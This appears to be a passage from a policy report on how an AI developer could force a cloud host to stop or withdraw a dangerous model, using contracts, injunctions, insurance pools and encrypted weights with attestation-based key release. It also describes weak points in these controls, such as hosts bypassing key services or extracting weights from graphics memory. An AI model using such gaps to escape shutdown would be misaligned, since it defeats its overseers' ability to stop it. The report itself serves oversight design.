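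Deleting the model immediately would usually be a mistake. Investigators may need it to find out what went wrong, and Larkspur may be able to fix the problem with a new filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Deletion also leaves some of the model's effects in place. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that biased decisions and dependent workflows can outlast a model or the contract for it. If Larkspur had found that its model made hidden errors in loan applications, a bank would need to know which past decisions to recheck.

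Larkspur and Northgate could still agree to weaken the clause later. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues more generally that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and is weakest when a great deal of money is at stake. It recommends that contracts for supervising AI laboratories specify what happens if a company leaves, restructures or evades its duties. It also recommends that investors, insurers, clouds and customers make supervision a condition of doing business with the laboratories. An insurer could, for instance, refuse to cover Larkspur unless the clause stayed in force. The paper concludes that a law will still be needed for companies unwilling to accept oversight.

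### How long a court order could take

If Northgate ignored the deadline, Larkspur could ask an American federal court for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one the same day in a real emergency, but it is safer to assume a few days. An order made without hearing the other side normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. To keep the model offline until trial, Larkspur would then need a preliminary injunction, which could take weeks to get. The trial might be more than a year away.

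Larkspur might not win the first order. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter* (2008), a company seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The judge also considers the balance of hardships and the public interest, and judges apply much the same test to restraining orders. Danger to outsiders, such as the victims of a biological attack, would count mainly toward the public interest, so to show irreparable harm Larkspur would have to point to effects on itself, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

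The judge can also make Larkspur put up money to cover Northgate's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The contract could set a modest sum in advance and state that a missed deadline causes irreparable harm. Judges don't have to accept either term, but both would probably help Larkspur.

Many commercial contracts send disputes to private arbitration instead, which could be slower. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally has 15 days after receiving the file to make an order. If Northgate ignored the order, Larkspur would still need a court to enforce it. The clause should therefore let Larkspur go straight to court.

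A fixed payment for each hour of delay might work faster than either. At $1 million an hour, Northgate's managers would know on the first afternoon that a two-day delay would cost the company $48 million. But American courts refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment, so the payment would have to be a reasonable estimate of Larkspur's loss.

None of this helps if Larkspur doesn't want to send the notice. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that developers could pool their losses from withdrawals, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. If ten developers each paid in $100 million a year, one year's contributions would cover about 90 percent of the $1.11 billion that Anthropic might lose in a month without its best model. The club would need strict rules, because a member could otherwise withdraw an unpopular model, call it dangerous and collect the money.

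### Encrypting the weights

Even under a perfect contract, the host would still control whether the model is shut down. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models analyse 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where someone could have stopped it, what was missing was usually legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, and usually technical for physical harms and for AI agents. Much of this depends on the language models' guesses about what might have happened, but it suggests that a legal right to stop an agent won't be enough on its own.

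Encryption would give the developer a technical power. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written with a security company, describes a system in which a host can run a model without being able to read it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, from the company that makes most of the chips used for AI, gives a similar sequence. In simplified form, it works like this:

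1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service, a secure system that releases keys only under set rules.
2. The host stores the encrypted files in its data centres. Without the key, they are useless.
3. The host starts a server in a protected mode. The processor encrypts part of its memory and prevents the host's staff and operating system from reading it.
4. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software as it loads. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
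5. The processor signs the fingerprint using a secret that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed proof is called an attestation.
6. The server sends the attestation to the key service, along with a fresh number that the service has just issued, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
7. The key service checks that the software and chips are on the developer's approved list. If they are, it sends the key in a form that only that protected server can open.
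8. The server decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering customers.

To withdraw the model, the developer tells the key service to refuse the next request for the key. Under one of the tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the model must fail to load when the server starts if its provider has disabled the key. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the host's emergency access lets it restart the service but never gives it the key. If the host changes the software to get round the rules, the fingerprint changes, and the key service refuses to release the key until someone approves the new version.

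The host can still cut the power or block the network, so either company could stop the model, and neither could run it on those servers without the other. Encryption would also make deletion easier to confirm. A developer that held the only copies of the key could destroy them, and every encrypted backup would become useless without anyone having to find it. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep the files and wait for a way to break the encryption.

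The protection doesn't seem to slow large models much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites measurements of less than 7 percent overhead for a small Llama model and almost none for one about nine times its size.

### Keys that servers already have

A server that has already received a key has the weights in memory, so even if the developer refuses the next key, it can keep answering requests until it restarts, which may be weeks later. A developer could fix this by requiring each server to renew its permission regularly and erase the weights if the key service denies the renewal. The host could not remove that check without changing the fingerprint. The server would also need a clock that the host couldn't turn back.

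Requiring servers to renew more often lets the developer stop them sooner, but it also makes a failure of the key service more disruptive. If each server must renew every *T* hours, the last one stops at most *T* hours after the developer starts refusing renewals. If the key service breaks down for *D* hours and renewals are spread evenly, roughly *D/T* of the servers stop by accident, or all of them if *D* is at least *T*.

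| Time between renewals | Longest wait for a full stop | Servers lost in a one-hour breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | All |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | About 17% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | About 4% |

The developer could reduce this problem by also sending a signed stop order that takes effect immediately. A cooperative host would pass the order on, and the model would stop within minutes. If the host blocked the order, the servers would still stop when their permission ran out. Servers could also try to renew their permission well before the deadline, so that they would keep running through a short breakdown.

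### Who controls the keys and the machines

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. The most convenient is the host's own key product, in an account that belongs to the developer. But the host could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights, so this offers little protection against a host that doesn't want to stop. The developer could instead run the key service on its own machines. This gives it more control, but it must then do difficult security engineering and maintain a reliable connection.

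The third choice is to put the key service inside the protected server. This suits the highest security levels because the key never leaves the protected area. Unless the software inside also took orders from the developer, this choice would be less helpful for a withdrawal, because the developer would have no key outside the server to withhold. Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed their system mainly to prevent theft, and the best design for that may not be the best for stopping a model.

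The host also owns the hardware, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks from what its system protects against. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that on recent NVIDIA chips the weights sit unencrypted in the graphics processor's memory, behind access controls, because encrypting that memory would slow the model too much. A determined host with skilled engineers might therefore be able to extract the weights.

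This is a more serious problem for theft than for an ordinary disagreement over safety. Amazon might take two days to answer a request it thought was unnecessary, but ordering engineers to break into a partner's protected servers would be hard to explain as caution, and the company would probably lose every other developer's trust. Encryption should therefore work fairly well against a host that is only reluctant or slow.

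The system also works only if the host never had a readable copy. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a developer whose weights have leaked can't decommission the systems other people build with them. A developer would therefore have to encrypt a model before first delivering it, and would gain little by encrypting it after hosts have had a readable copy.

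Some arrangements rule out a key controlled by the developer. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models presumably entitles Microsoft to usable weights, so OpenAI might break the contract by withholding the key. Servers on the Pentagon's closed networks couldn't contact a key service at Anthropic, and the government would probably insist on controlling any key service inside them.

### What companies have deployed

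AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all sell protected computing, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that these cloud products provide some of the guarantees the design needs. NVIDIA also documents a version for AI laboratories that run their own software on dedicated machines, which the infrastructure's owner cannot see inside. This version would suit a service such as Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic already controls the software.

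Google has come closest to using this technology for a frontier model on someone else's machines. In May 2026, NVIDIA announced that companies could try Gemini 3.0 in preview on Dell servers, with confidential computing to protect the model, and that SpaceXAI's models would follow. In these cases, the developer wants to keep the weights secret from the customer hosting the model. Google therefore has a commercial reason to solve much the same problem for Gemini that Anthropic has with Claude on Google Cloud.

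Other products use protected servers mainly to keep customers' data private. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service designed so that neither the cloud company nor Cohere, an AI developer, can read a customer's prompts. A system can protect prompts without giving the developer control over the weights, so these products are weak evidence that a developer could stop a model.

There is no public sign that Anthropic holds the encryption keys to Claude on Bedrock, or that OpenAI holds the keys to its models on Foundry. In August, OpenAI announced stronger encryption for Astra's weights but did not say whether it would cover hosts' copies.

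### The case against a developer's switch

Hosts and customers have good reasons to resist these controls. A hospital that uses Claude through Bedrock already depends on Amazon's servers. Under a key system, it would also depend on Anthropic's key service, the connection between the two, and whoever checks the attestations. Cohere's service, for example, relies on Intel for that check, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. A hacker or disgruntled employee who got control of the key service could shut the model down on every cloud at once.

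*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts that developers often know more than anyone else about a model's dangers. But they don't always know a customer's legal duties or how much damage a stop would do, and the paper calls this "authority without consequence". The phrase is a little unfair because the developer would lose revenue, but it is more accurate about the damage to customers.

A developer could also use the switch to bargain. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls this "withdrawal leverage" and argues that the mere possibility of losing access weakens a customer that has built its work around one model. Larkspur wouldn't have to threaten to cut off a hospital during a price negotiation, because both sides would know it could.

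Customers outside the United States have a further objection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a government order can remove a model they use through a commercial service at any time, without notice. If Anthropic held every key, officials would need to pressure only one company to stop the model everywhere, including on servers in Europe. A French bank might reasonably conclude that giving the developer this control also gives it to the American government.

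Customers can reduce the damage from a pause or withdrawal by preparing to switch systems. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) advises them to negotiate help with moving to another system when a contract ends, and notes that EU financial rules already emphasize exit arrangements for important technology suppliers. A small company may be unable to afford to keep a second model ready.

A neutral key holder could answer some of the other objections. NVIDIA's trust model already separates the role of releasing keys from the roles of developer and host. An independent body could withhold a key when it received a signed safety finding, but refuse to do so over an unpaid bill or a price dispute. It could also keep renewing permission for a few days if the developer's systems failed. It might give hospitals and power companies extra time, provided the danger didn't come from their own use of the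 model. The developer would then depend on another organisation to act quickly, but that organisation would have no revenue from the model to lose.
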